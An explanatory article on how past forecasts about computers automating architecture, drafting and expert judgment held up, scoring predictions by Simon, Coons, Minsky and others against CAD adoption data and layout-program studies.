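# How well past predictions about automating design and professional judgment held up

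## What makes a forecast about automating experts right or wrong?

Since the late 1950s, researchers, officials and company heads have predicted that computers would take over tasks, or whole jobs, that people can do only after long training. These forecasts have covered architects, engineers, drafters, graphic designers, programmers, doctors, managers and lawyers. Many included a date, and a good number of those dates have passed. The forecasts are still hard to check because few forecasters wrote down which event would prove them right.

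Design here means deciding what a thing will be like before anyone makes it, whether it is a building, an electric motor, a poster or a program. Professional judgment means a trained person's decision about a particular case that no written rule settles, such as a diagnosis, a loan or legal advice. Both seemed hard to automate for the same reason, and *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) gives an early account of it. Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist who had turned to computing, wrote the paper with Allen Newell and delivered it as a lecture on 14 November 1957.

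Simon and Newell called a problem well-structured if a person can state it explicitly and in numbers and then solve it with a known, affordable method of calculation. Every other problem is ill-structured. Their examples, reprinted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, include an executive drafting a sick-leave policy, who needs words that arithmetic cannot supply, and a school system with a goal but no exact way to measure whether it has met it. They also noted that most practical problems have no workable algorithm. They placed the majority of executive decisions toward the ill-structured end and conceded that these still belonged to the experienced manager's "judgment and intuition". Later writers have used "ill-structured" a little more broadly, for problems whose goals, constraints or possible solutions are not fully stated at the outset. A client's request for a house usually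 leaves all three incomplete.

Simon told the audience that one computer was already designing small standard electric motors for a manufacturer, from the customer's specifications to the final design. Because the motors were standard, the product range was fixed, which makes much of motor design a well-structured problem.

Later forecasts concerned several kinds of software. People use computer-aided design (CAD) software to draw, model or analyse designs. An expert system applies if-then rules collected from human specialists. Statistical prediction, also called mechanical or actuarial prediction, uses a fixed formula to make a judgment from recorded data, for example to estimate how a student will do at university from school grades and test scores.

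### Capability, adoption and employment

A capability forecast is a claim that a machine will be able to do a task to a stated standard by a stated date. An adoption forecast is a claim that organisations will use the machine for that task by a stated date. An employment forecast is a claim about how many people will work in an occupation, or what they will be paid, once the machine is in use. An occupation is a set of tasks, or pieces of work, done by one kind of worker. People move from one claim to another without noticing, usually from "it can do the task" to "the occupation will shrink".

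Professional chess is a tiny occupation, but it shows that a forecast can be right that a machine will outplay the experts and still be wrong that their jobs will disappear. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, by 3½ games to 2½, fulfilling the forecast that a machine would one day outplay the best human. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan said he thought players would not give up. They had used computers as archives for decades, and he expected them to use the new programs as analysts and tutors. Nearly thirty years later, people still earn a living at chess and still contest a human world title.

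Spectators want to watch people play chess, which protects players from automation. People whose customers want only a finished drawing don't have that protection, and their jobs depend a good deal on how much more customers buy when the price falls. The price elasticity of demand measures this as the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose two offices of 100 people adopt the same software, which removes a tenth of the labour from each drawing, and the price of a drawing also falls by a tenth. If the elasticity is 0.2, customers buy 2 per cent more drawings and the office needs about 92 people. If it is 2, customers buy 20 per cent more and the office needs 108.

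### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires seven entries: who made it, when, what they claimed, when it was due, the resolution criterion, the outcome, and any error. The resolution criterion is the observable event that settles whether the forecast came true, and it is the entry most often missing from old forecasts. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, includes both clear and vague examples. A 1977 forecast put the average fuel efficiency of American cars in 2000 at 27 to 29 miles per gallon, which anyone can check against the statistics. A 1964 forecast predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess program, or a program that can only pass IQ tests, would count.

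A forecast can be wrong about timing, scope or mechanism. In a timing error, the event happens earlier or later than predicted. In a scope error, the machine does more or less of the work than predicted. In a mechanism error, the change comes about in a different way than predicted, even if the date is right. One forecast can contain all three errors.

A single hit or miss shows little about the forecaster. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, can only be judged over a set of claims. If a forecaster gives each of ten claims a 70 per cent chance, about seven should come true, though the number will vary by luck. If the claims are independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will get six, seven or eight right about seven times in ten, and four or fewer only about one time in twenty. Getting four right is therefore a reason to distrust the 70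 per cent figure, but getting six is not.

Open Philanthropy found that most long-range forecasters gave no probabilities, which makes their records hard to judge. Being right half the time is a poor result for claims made with 90 per cent confidence, but it is the expected result at 50 per cent. Good calibration can also make uninformative forecasts look impressive, as when someone gives even odds on every toss of a fair coin.

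A reference class is a set of similar past cases used to estimate how likely a new claim is. Suppose a collector finds twenty old claims that a machine would take over some expert task within ten years, and three came true on time. A new claim of that kind then has a starting probability of 15 per cent. If five of the twenty each concerned a single narrow, measurable task, and two of those came true, a new claim that is also narrow starts at 40 per cent. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call this reasoning the outside view. They cite evidence that it improves accuracy in some fields, but complain that people who use it rarely justify their choice of reference class.

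### Four predictions from 1957

Simon ended the Pittsburgh lecture with four predictions that he said would come true within ten years, by November 1967.

| Claim | Resolution criterion | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer will be "the world's chess champion", unless the rules bar it | Nearly clear: it wins the title, or beats the titleholder in a match | May 1997 | Timing, by a factor of four; partly mechanism |
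| A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | Leaves open what is important and how much the machine must find for itself | 1976, 1989, 1996 or 2026, depending on the reading | Timing |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value" | Leaves open which critics, how many, and how much value | Disputed | Cannot be scored |
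| Most theories in psychology will take the form of programs, or of qualitative statements about programs | Needs a count of theories that nobody made | Not by 1967 | Timing and mechanism |

Chess has the clearest criterion of the four, but people still argued about it. Crocker (1997), in the mailing-list reply *Re*, argued that Deep Blue had not earned the title, since its makers had tuned it to beat one man and it would probably have lost in the qualifying rounds. On the more natural reading, Deep Blue's win counts, and it came thirty-nine and a half years after the lecture. Three years before the match, in *OMNI INTERVIEW* (Stewart, 1994), Simon explained the delay by saying he had expected a huge increase in effort on computer chess, which never came. The forecast therefore rested on an unstated assumption about what other researchers would choose to work on.

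Deep Blue's method also differed from the one Simon and Newell had hoped for in 1957, which was to search selectively, by rules of thumb, as people do. Deep Blue could calculate 200 million positions a second, whereas a human player almost certainly never considers more than a thousand branches before a move. Its speed had doubled since it lost to Kasparov in 1996, but this let it look ahead only a fraction of a move further. Writing after the match, Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata credited its much stronger play mainly to added chess knowledge. That partly supports the 1957 view, but they also acknowledged that the machine's basic strategy was not meant to imitate a human.

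Whether the theorem prediction came true depends on what counts as "discover" and "important". In *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, Sullivan (1997) identified the 1996 proof that all Robbins algebras are Boolean as a match. An automated reasoning program at Argonne National Laboratory found the proof, settling a question that had been open for about sixty years, but it did not "discover" the theorem, because Herbert Robbins had posed the problem. Sullivan also listed the four-colour theorem (1976) and the proof that no finite projective plane of order 10 exists (1989), both of which needed computers and human thought. A reader who requires a famous problem and a machine that does most of the finding might not count the prediction as fulfilled until the AI proofs of 2026. Simon told Stewart that it had come true by 1967, but did not name the theorem.

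Simon judged his 1957 forecast about music by a looser standard than the one he had set. He had predicted that critics would find "considerable aesthetic value" in computer-composed music. To test this, he played recordings of two computer-composed pieces from the University of Illinois, the *ILIAC Suite* and the *Computer Cantata*, to several professional musicians without identifying them. They found the music aesthetically interesting, and he counted that as a pass. Aesthetic interest is a weaker standard than considerable aesthetic value. In the same lecture as the forecast, Simon had reported that a competent judge found the ILIAC computer's output "aesthetically interesting". By that standard, the prediction was already true when he made it.

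The psychology prediction was about adoption, since it depended on what psychologists would choose to do. Simon admitted to Stewart that one could quibble about "most", but the evidence suggests the prediction missed by more than that. In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein went through the 1960s annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, a natural home for the new approach, and found that as late as 1969 it ran no simulations of thinking. Its computer was in use for 83 hours in an average week of 1965–66, and 56 of those went on debugging and maintenance. At Simon's own university, most of the younger psychologists he tried to recruit "did not become believers". Computer models of the mind won wide acceptance only after personal computers reached the laboratories in the late 1970s, and Simon agreed that lack of access to computers had caused much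 of the delay.

Assessors disagree about how many of the four predictions came true. Simon told Stewart that three had, with chess late. In a 1998 e-mail exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the set "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make the same predictions again. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019), a blog post on defence management, counts only one, chess, as having come true, thirty years late. It is hard to defend any of them on the original wording and date. Forecasters are generally poor judges of their own results. When Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions, the predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

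Simon's most sweeping prediction in the lecture cannot be scored. He said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but he gave no date. The mathematician Richard Bellman immediately objected that it was irresponsible to talk of machines that think, learn and create without carefully defining those words. Simon and Newell replied that they meant exactly what the words mean when applied to people.

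### Why a list of famous quotations is not a sample

The chess prediction is far better known than the three made alongside it. AGIRecord, an online list of failed AI forecasts, quotes only that one. People who compile such lists pick predictions that are short, tied to a date and wrong, and readers then take the lists as a fair picture of how forecasters did.

Two accurate forecasts of the same event get much less attention. In the 1994 interview, Simon revised his chess estimate to forty years from the lecture, which gives 1997. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig also arrived at 1997 in the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, by plotting the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extending the line.

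Some famous failed predictions have been repeated without their context or may have been misquoted. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of the best-known quotations to their sources. Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, for example, came with an account of the jobs in which people would keep an advantage. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and a researcher who had spent time with the reporter recalled that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context.

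Doubters also left fewer predictions on record. Most early papers in the field don't predict how fast it would progress, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason than enthusiasts to publish a date. Bellman made the same point in his 1958 *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, with a sardonic rule for would-be prophets: "Never make negative predictions."

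Larger collections have a similar problem. Of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI that Muehlhauser examined, about 70 per cent came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, or one man's series of interviews. He thought people with different acquaintances might have found a rather different set. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still draws on a database of 95 old predictions to argue for caution about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The experts in that database contradicted one another, and their forecasts looked no different from those of lay people. Their disagreement is a sound reason for caution, but a collection of only the predictions that reached print can't show how often experts in general were overconfident.

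Selective examples can also make optimists look more accurate than they are. Anyone can list experts who declared flight or space travel impossible shortly before it happened, and *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) counters such a list with the failed promises of self-driving cars made in 1958 and 2016. Both lists are accurate, but neither shows how often forecasts of either kind are wrong.

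Measuring how often forecasts were right requires a source that recorded them before the outcomes were known and included cautious forecasts as well as bold ones. The earliest such survey that Muehlhauser found dates from 1972 and covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near artificial intelligence. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27 per cent said within twenty years, 32 per cent said twenty to fifty, and 42 per cent said more than fifty. Two years earlier, a *Life* reporter had written that everyone he checked with agreed such a machine was coming and that "give us 15 years" was a common remark.

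## When did the computer tools forecast for architects and engineers arrive?

Forecasts about design tools are easier to check than forecasts about machine intelligence, because an office either has the tool or doesn't. Many of these forecasts started from Sketchpad, a program Ivan Sutherland wrote as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The final version was running by the end of summer 1962. According to Weisberg (2006), most histories of the CAD industry credit Sutherland with the first interactive graphic system for engineering design and drafting.

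### What Sketchpad could do and what it cost

*Sketchpad, a Man-Machine Graphical Communication System* (Sutherland, 1963) explains its drawing method with a hexagon. The user sits at a screen with push buttons and a light pen, a stylus whose position on the glass the computer can track. When the user presses "draw", a line stretches from the pen's starting point like a rubber band. Six lines make a rough closed figure. The user then draws a circle, moves each corner of the figure onto it, and points to pairs of sides to make them equal in length. When the user flicks a switch, the computer adjusts the figure until all these conditions hold, which makes the hexagon regular.

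Sutherland called the conditions constraints. For each kind of constraint, a short program calculated an error, the amount by which the drawing broke the constraint. If a line was supposed to be vertical, the error was the horizontal distance between its ends. The computer moved each point in turn to where the sum of the squared errors was smallest, then repeated the process. No step could raise the total, so the drawing settled. This was slow when many parts depended on one another, so Sketchpad first looked for an order in which it could place every point correctly in a single pass.

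The computer stored the relations between lines as well as the lines themselves, so a change to one part carried through the rest. A user could define a symbol once, copy it hundreds of times, and change every copy by changing the original. Users could also draw a truss bridge, put a load on it, and read the forces in its members about thirty seconds later.

Sketchpad worked well for repetitive drawings. Sutherland laid out about 900 hexagons in half an hour, including the time it took to work out how, while the laboratory's drafting department estimated two days for a similar pattern. Ordinary drawings were harder, and one new user spent ten hours on a circuit with about 40 transistors before giving up and deciding to draw it by hand. Sutherland concluded that computer drawing was worthwhile only if the user got "something more out of the drawing than just a drawing", and that using it for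 routine drawings was still a long way off. Publicity was less careful. According to the caption on a photograph from about 1963, reproduced in the Computer History Museum's *Man demonstrating Sketchpad on the TX-2*, the computer was completing the engineer's design and "eliminating quantities of intermediate drawings and tasks of the draftsman".

Sketchpad ran on the TX-2 at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, then one of the fastest computers in existence, and the project used about 600 hours of its time. Marvin Minsky later put the machine's value at perhaps $3 million. If an owner spread that sum over five years of 2,000 working hours each, the machine would cost $300 an hour. With a drafter paid $3 an hour, the drafter and the machine together would cost 101 times as much as the drafter alone. In general, if the machine costs *c* an hour and the drafter earns *w*, the machine pays for itself only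 when it multiplies the drafter's output by more than 1 + *c*/*w*. In the best case, Sutherland's hexagons, Sketchpad was about 32 times faster than drawing by hand, so although it could do the work, no drawing office had a reason to buy it at that price.

### What forecasters expected in the 1960s

The cost problem was familiar before Sketchpad existed. In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960), he proposed that computers should take over this preparatory work while people set the goals and judged the results. He imagined an engineer and a computer drawing on the same surface, with the computer as a precise draftsman. But he wrote that any large computer was too fast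 and too costly for one person to think with, so he proposed time-sharing, in which one machine switches rapidly among many users. He thought people might reach shared "thinking centers" over leased lines within 10 or 15 years.

Licklider conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but he expected a "fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much military thinking by themselves until 1980. He reckoned this would leave five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

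Architects discussed the question at a one-day conference in Boston in December 1964, for which nearly 600 people registered. The proceedings, the Boston Architectural Center's *Architecture and the Computer* (1964), contain an unusually full set of forecasts by named speakers. H. Morse Payne, the centre's president, opened the conference by saying that technicians expected the computer to make "a major penetration into our profession within five to ten years".

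Steven Coons, an MIT mechanical engineer who had sat on Sutherland's thesis committee, described the tool. An architect would sketch on a screen with a pen, and the computer would true up the lines. When the architect typed in a dimension, the computer would adjust the rest of the drawing to fit. It would check the design against building codes and wind loads and show it in perspective from any viewpoint. Finally, it would semi-automatically prepare the structural, heating, plumbing and electrical drawings, so that no water pipe could accidentally run through a ventilation duct.

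Coons expected car and aircraft makers to have such systems within a very short time. He hoped they would be practical for architects in five years, at a cost bearable "even to the single architect". Small offices would connect to a large shared computer much as they connected to the telephone or the electricity supply.

Minsky gave two forecasts on the evening panel, a bold one and one he presented as conservative. The conservative forecast started with prices. He said Sketchpad had occupied a computer worth perhaps $3 million, while a graphics console on MIT's new time-shared system used $300,000 of equipment. On a system built that year, the figure should be $30,000, and by 1970 he expected it to be about the price of a car. Within ten years, he predicted, graphics installations would be available in the office if there was demand.

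Minsky also predicted, in the same short-range list, that by 1970 a person would be able to tell a computer the facts about a situation, "possibly in English" and with value judgments included, and the computer would make the decisions if asked. His bold forecast was that "in no more than 30 years" computers might be as intelligent as people or more so, contractors would have to face automated construction, and architects would have to face automated design.

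Walter Gropius, the founder of the Bauhaus, sent a paper that the moderator read aloud. He had an open mind about the machines but could not yet see how an average architect would use them when the need arose. He asked whether the profession would need a new kind of assistant to put its problems into the computer's language, and whether an office would ever have its own computer or would have to rent time at a centre.

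Other speakers answered both questions well. Coons thought architects would not need to learn programming, because people like him were working to let them use computers directly. On ownership, the MIT planner Aaron Fleisher observed that only a very rich person could have built an automobile in 1820. He added that time-sharing might become unnecessary if console prices kept falling as Minsky said. Fleisher's aside proved a better guide to how the tools arrived than the main speakers' plans for shared computers.

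The most thorough sceptic in the volume was the architect Christopher Alexander, who used computers in his own design research. He compared a computer to an army of clerks who follow rules exactly and have no initiative. An hour on an IBM 7090 equalled a thousand clerks working for a thousand hours, but he could think of very few design problems that such an army could help with. He also argued that an architect set on using a computer would keep only the parts of a problem that could be encoded, which were often the trivial ones.

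Alexander was writing about solving design problems, where the objection had force, but it mattered much less for drawing. Minsky gave the example of an architect who has finished a set of drawings and then wants to change all the windows. With pencil and paper, the architect and the drafter run out of time and patience. On a system like Sketchpad, the architect changes one window and the others change too, which is useful even without a deep theory of design.

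### When drawing software reached ordinary offices

Coons was right that large manufacturers would be the first to use computer design tools. General Motors Research Laboratories' *The GM DAC-I System* (1964) describes a laboratory that had been running since 1963, with a large computer, a graphic console and a data file that held the current state of a design. In *Design Augmented by Computers*, Jacks (1966) wrote that the goal was for a designer to draw a rough sketch on the screen and develop it into a final, exact design "without translating it into computer language". The company used the system on cars until the late 1960s. According to the Computer History Museum's *Computerizing Car Design*, a new president then shelved it and broke up the team. General Motors could afford the equipment, so price alone does not explain why it stopped.

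Manufacturers of the equipment also had trouble finding buyers. Machover (1967), in *CRT Graphic Terminals*, recalled that for several years after 1960 his company felt it had "a cure for which there was, as yet, no known disease". By 1967 he thought use of the equipment was spreading quickly in research and business.

In 1968 several people who had worked on graphics for the TX-2 founded Applicon, one of the first CAD companies. *How CAD Became Universal* (2025) puts the price of the early commercial systems at about $150,000 per workstation, more than most manufacturing and construction firms could pay. Cheaper software for small computers reached very few buyers at first. Shapr3D's *Tom Lazear and VersaCAD* describes a pipe-drafting program of the late 1970s that sold to about half a dozen companies. It appealed mainly to large firms, which preferred to buy from established suppliers.

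The best early count comes from the United States General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It sent a questionnaire to 800 firms that had designed buildings and other works for the government, and analysed 745 replies. GAO's *Use of Computers by Firms Providing Architect-Engineer Services to Federal Agencies* (1980) reports the firms' computer use in December 1978, fourteen years after the Boston conference. By then, 95 per cent of engineering firms used computers somewhere in the design process, either directly or through consultants, as did 39 per cent of firms that did only architecture.

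Few firms of any kind used computers for drawing. GAO counted 322 firms that used them for structural engineering, 64 for drafting and 29 for perspective views. At most three of the 64 did only architecture. The sample was not random, and because it consisted of firms with federal contracts, it probably leaned towards larger and better-equipped offices, so computer drawing was presumably even rarer in the profession as a whole.

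Engineers had adopted computers sooner because they wanted answers that people could not practically work out by hand. This was also the most common main reason firms gave GAO for using computers. As Licklider and Coons had foreseen, many firms used shared computers, with 266 using commercial time-sharing services and 252 using their own machines. But firms used the shared computers for calculations and hardly ever for drawings.

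Small offices could afford drawing software once it ran on personal computers. The best-known program, AutoCAD, went on sale in December 1982, and from about 1983 an office could assemble a drawing workstation for less than the price of a new car. More capable systems still cost more. Shapr3D's *Miscellaneous companies* lists a complete PC-based system with a 19-inch monitor at $21,190 in August 1988.

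Use of these tools spread more slowly than their price fell. A Royal Institute of British Architects survey for 1989 found that 65 per cent of practices had a computer, up from 47 per cent two years earlier. The most common use was word processing, in 59 per cent of practices. Only 25 per cent used two-dimensional CAD and 17 per cent three-dimensional CAD.

Landscape architects in the United States followed a similar course. *Assessing the Impact of Computer Use on Landscape Architecture Professional Practice* (Tai, 2001) reviewed surveys of the profession. In 1983 most used computers for letters, accounts and record-keeping. By 1993 CAD was common for construction drawings, but few used software for conceptual design. By 1994 computers were an integral part of practice. Tai's own survey of more than a hundred officers of the profession's American society found that computers had reached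 every area of the work and improved the quality of drawings. Few respondents thought computers had made the designs more creative.

Firms still had difficulties with computer-aided design (CAD) after it reached the office. Golish, McCunn and Symonds, in *The Use of Design Automation Software by Government-Contracted Architect/Engineer Firms*, wrote for the US Army Corps of Engineers that most firms saw great potential in CAD. But clients asked for files in many different formats, and meeting those demands could disrupt a firm's schedules, quality control and profits.

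The last part of Coons's description, a set of drawings that cannot contradict one another, took longest to arrive. It requires building information modelling, in which the software produces every drawing from a single model of the building. According to Architectural Record (2007), about 10 per cent of American architecture firms used this modelling for paid work in 2007. By about 2015 the share was 96 per cent among firms with 50 or more employees, 72 per cent among mid-sized firms and 28 per cent among small ones, according to AECCafe's *Building design revenue topped $28 Billion in 2015*. So half a century after Coons promised coordinated drawings to the smallest office, most small firms still lacked them.

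### How much of the delay was the price of hardware

*How CAD Became Universal* attributes the spread of CAD largely to the steep drop in the cost of computing. The table uses the break-even rule from the Sketchpad example to show roughly how large that effect was. It again assumes five years of 2,000 hours each, uses round figures for a drafter's hourly wage, and ignores interest, maintenance and training.

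| Machine | Price | Cost per hour | Drafter's wage per hour | Speed-up needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TX-2, 1962 | $3,000,000 | $300 | $3 | 101 times |
| Commercial workstation, early 1970s | $150,000 | $15 | $4 | 4.8 times |
| PC-based system, 1988 | $21,190 | $2.12 | $10 | 1.2 times |

In the early 1970s, a computer drafting system was worth buying only if it made drafters almost five times faster, which was plausible for repetitive parts but not for most buildings. Aircraft makers and large engineering firms therefore bought systems years before architects did. The price had to fall a long way before routine drawings were worth doing on a computer, and by 1988 a speedup of about a fifth was enough to justify the purchase.

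Minsky's arithmetic also shows that the car forecast was wrong about how fast prices would fall. Going from $30,000 in 1964 to roughly $3,000 in 1970, about the price of an ordinary new car, would have required a drop of about 32 per cent a year. Between the $150,000 workstation of about 1970 and the 1988 system, prices fell by about 10 per cent a year, or about 16 per cent after inflation. The comparison is rough because the later machine did far more.

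Part of the earlier fall in price probably came from moving from single-user to shared computers. This cut the capital cost per user very quickly, but the saving was available only once. After that, the price could fall only as fast as electronics became cheaper.

Hardware was only part of the reason for the delay. Small offices could afford the equipment by 1983, but in 1989 three-quarters of British practices still did not draw with two-dimensional CAD. General use also had to wait for better software, training, libraries of standard parts, and agreement with clients and consultants about files. A forecaster who predicted equipment prices correctly, and assumed general use would follow as soon as small offices could afford it, would have been several years too early.

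### The forecasts scored

In 1970, the MIT architect Nicholas Negroponte published *The Architecture Machine*, which describes a computer that would get to know a particular architect through conversation and become a partner in the design. URBAN5, the experimental program he had built with colleagues, worked with ten-foot cubes and fell far short of this forecast.

In the same years the architect Yona Friedman proposed a machine that would let future residents design their own homes. They would choose and arrange rooms at a keyboard and learn the consequences of each choice without going through an architect. William Mitchell, in his 1977 textbook *Computer-Aided Architectural Design*, was confident that computers would become established in architects' offices in the 1980s.

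| Forecast | Due | Resolution criterion | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tools** | | | | |
| Coons, 1964: architects use drawing consoles at a cost bearable "even to the single architect" | End of 1969 | A one-person office can afford one | About 1983 | Timing, 13 years; mechanism (own computer, not a shared one) |
| Minsky, 1964: a console ties up as much capital as a car | 1970 | Compare the prices | About 1983 | Timing, 13 years |
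| Minsky, 1964: graphics installations available in the office | 1974 | Leaves open which offices and how many | On sale by the early 1970s; in a quarter of British practices by 1989 | None, or 15 years, depending on the reading |
| Coons, 1964: software produces drawings that agree with one another | "Eventually" | Needs a share of firms | 10 per cent of US firms in 2007; most large firms by about 2015 | Right in content; timing cannot be scored |
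| Mitchell, 1977: computers establish themselves in architects' offices | 1980s | Needs a share of offices | 65 per cent of British practices by 1989, mainly for word processing | Small |
| **Machine designers** | | | | |
| Air Force study group, by 1960: machines alone do much military thinking | 1980 at the earliest | Leaves open how much | Not by 1980 | None, since it set only an earliest date |
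| Minsky, 1964: a computer takes facts and values, possibly in English, and decides | 1970 | Leaves open how good the decisions must be | About 2022 | Timing, about 52 years |
| Minsky, 1964: computers may equal or exceed human intelligence | End of 1994 | None, and "may" softens the claim | Not by 1994; arguable in 2026 | Timing, at least 30 years |
| Negroponte, 1970: a machine partner that knows its architect | None | None | Partly, in the 2020s | Cannot be scored |
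| Friedman, about 1970: residents design their homes by machine | None | None | Software exists; few homes come about this way | Cannot be scored |

The tool forecasts were accurate about what the tools would do but wrong about when they would arrive. Nearly everything Coons described in 1964, from typed dimensions to the walk through an unbuilt plaza, is now ordinary software. In the two cases that can be measured, the forecasts took between three and four times as long to come true as expected. Coons allowed five years for the tool, and it took about eighteen. Minsky allowed about six years for a console to reach the price he forecast, and it took about nineteen. The error in Simon's chess forecast was close to this, although three cases are too few to establish a rule.

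Mitchell's forecast was much more accurate, but it was also easier to make. By 1977 the systems were already on sale and their prices were visibly falling, so Mitchell was predicting how an existing product would spread. Coons and Minsky had to predict how a research program on a $3 million computer would become a product at all.

Licklider's forecast does not fit easily into the table. He expected the partnership between people and computers to last fifteen years, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". It could therefore have ended in any year between 1975 and 2465, so no date could have refuted the forecast. His forecast of the order of events was more useful. He expected a long period in which people set the goals and computers did the searching, calculating and drawing, and design offices have worked that way since the 1980s.

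### Where the machine designers stand in 2026

Minsky's forecast about plain English came true, but in a form that nobody in Boston described. Since late 2022, anyone has been able to give a chatbot the facts about a site and their own preferences and get a recommendation. The recommendation may not be good enough to follow, and Minsky set no standard for judging it.

The thirty-year forecast had not come true by 1994, when no computer matched a person's general intelligence and architects were still replacing drawing boards with CAD. In 2026 the claim is much harder to dismiss, since AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. If the forecast is accepted as fulfilled now, it took 62 years, about twice as long as predicted. Proportionally, the most ambitious forecast of the evening was then off by less than Coons's modest one.

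Automated building design has developed more slowly. Programs that lay out floor plans date from the 1960s, but none took over the architect's work. The American Institute of Architects' *The Architect's Journey to Specification 2024* (2025) found that only 6 per cent of the profession regularly used AI at work and most firms had not begun to implement it. The most common applications were chatbots, image generators and tools for correcting text.

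That survey predates the strongest current models, so regular use is probably higher now. But the applications it lists assist an architect who remains in charge, an arrangement Licklider expected to last a long time. A request for a building is still an ill-structured problem, and someone has to settle the open points with the client. For most large buildings in the United States, a licensed architect or engineer must also seal the drawings and take responsibility for them.

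## Why did programs that lay out floor plans not replace architects?

In the 1960s several researchers tried to automate the arrangement of rooms because it was a part of architecture they could score with a number. A plan scored better if it reduced walking by putting the rooms with the most traffic between them close together.

### How the programs worked

The method starts with a count of trips. Mitchell described the simplest way to record them, in a square table that lists every room along both the top and the side. Each cell holds the traffic between one pair of rooms. The program then looks for the positions that make the total walking as small as possible. If *f* is the number of trips between two rooms and *d* is the distance between them, the cost of a plan is

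*C* = Σ *f* × *d*

added up over every pair of rooms. Suppose four rooms stand in a row, one unit apart, and the daily trips between them are as follows.

| Pair | Trips | Distance in the order A, B, C, D | Trips × distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| B and C | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| C and D | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| A and C | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B and D | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| A and D | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 29 | | 36 |

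No other order costs less than 36. The worst, C, A, D, B, costs 57, and the average over all orders is about 48.

Four rooms can be arranged in only 24 orders, few enough to check by hand, but ten rooms can be arranged in 3,628,800. According to Christopher Alexander, the IBM 7090 took a hundred-thousandth of a second for each elementary operation. If checking an order took one multiplication and one addition for each pair of rooms, the machine would have needed about an hour to try every order of ten rooms and nearly ninety years for fifteen.

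Programs therefore took shortcuts. In *Computer Aided Layout Programs*, McGinnis divided the widely available ones into construction programs and improvement programs. A construction program adds rooms one at a time. In the example, it might start with A and B, the busiest pair, then place C beside B and D beside C. This reaches the best order after a few trials.

An improvement program starts from a complete plan and swaps rooms as long as swapping lowers the cost, so it can get stuck. The order D, A, B, C has a cost of 50, and swapping any two neighbouring rooms raises it. A program that tried only those swaps would stop there, 14 above the minimum.

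Someone also had to record the trips. James Souder and Welden Clark described a hospital study in the Boston Architectural Center's 1964 proceedings. They logged the time of each trip, the kind of person making it, where it began and ended, its purpose, and what the person carried. They put the log on punched paper tape so that a computer could sort it. People still drew the plans, and the computer compared the traffic in each. One plan stacked all the beds in a tower above the treatment rooms, and another spread the treatment rooms among the wards.

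### Tests against people

In 1967 Nigel Cross, a British design researcher trained as an architect, studied computer-aided design without a computer because the systems that interested him did not exist yet. In *Can a Machine Design?* (2001), Cross recalled giving architects a brief and asking each for a sketch design. They could write questions on cards in front of a television camera, and a small team of architects and building engineers in another room sent answers to a screen, usually after about thirty seconds.

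Cross ran ten of these sessions, each about an hour long. The architects sent few messages, often several minutes apart, yet all of them found the work hard and stressful. They said the main benefit was speed, because they got quick answers that they trusted.

Cross then reversed the roles, so that the hidden team had to produce a design that satisfied the architect. This time the architect had fun and the team found the work hard. Cross concluded that a computer should do the drawing, go as far as it could alone, and prompt the designer for the decisions it was not competent to make.

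Cross tested real layout programs for his doctorate, which he finished in 1974. He compared automatic programs, unaided people, and designers using interactive programs on the same room layouts. He expected the designers with interactive programs to do best, as research at Edinburgh University on route-planning problems had suggested. But they did worse than the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. This was partly because the designers had to work through teletype terminals and crude displays.

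Researchers disagreed about whether people or programs produced better factory layouts, which use the same formula. *Comparison of Computer Algorithms and Visual Based Methods for Plant Layout* (Scriabin and Vergin, 1975) found that people working without a computer produced better layouts than the programs did.

A reply, *A Note on “Comparison of Computer Algorithms and Visual Based Methods”*, attributed this result to the kind of problem they had chosen. It measured flow dominance, the standard deviation of the flows as a percentage of their average. When this is high, a few heavy routes carry most of the traffic, and a person can probably spot them by eye. In the four-room example it is about 70 per cent. The reply found that programs did better than people below 200 per cent, and recommended leaving problems near or above that level to people.

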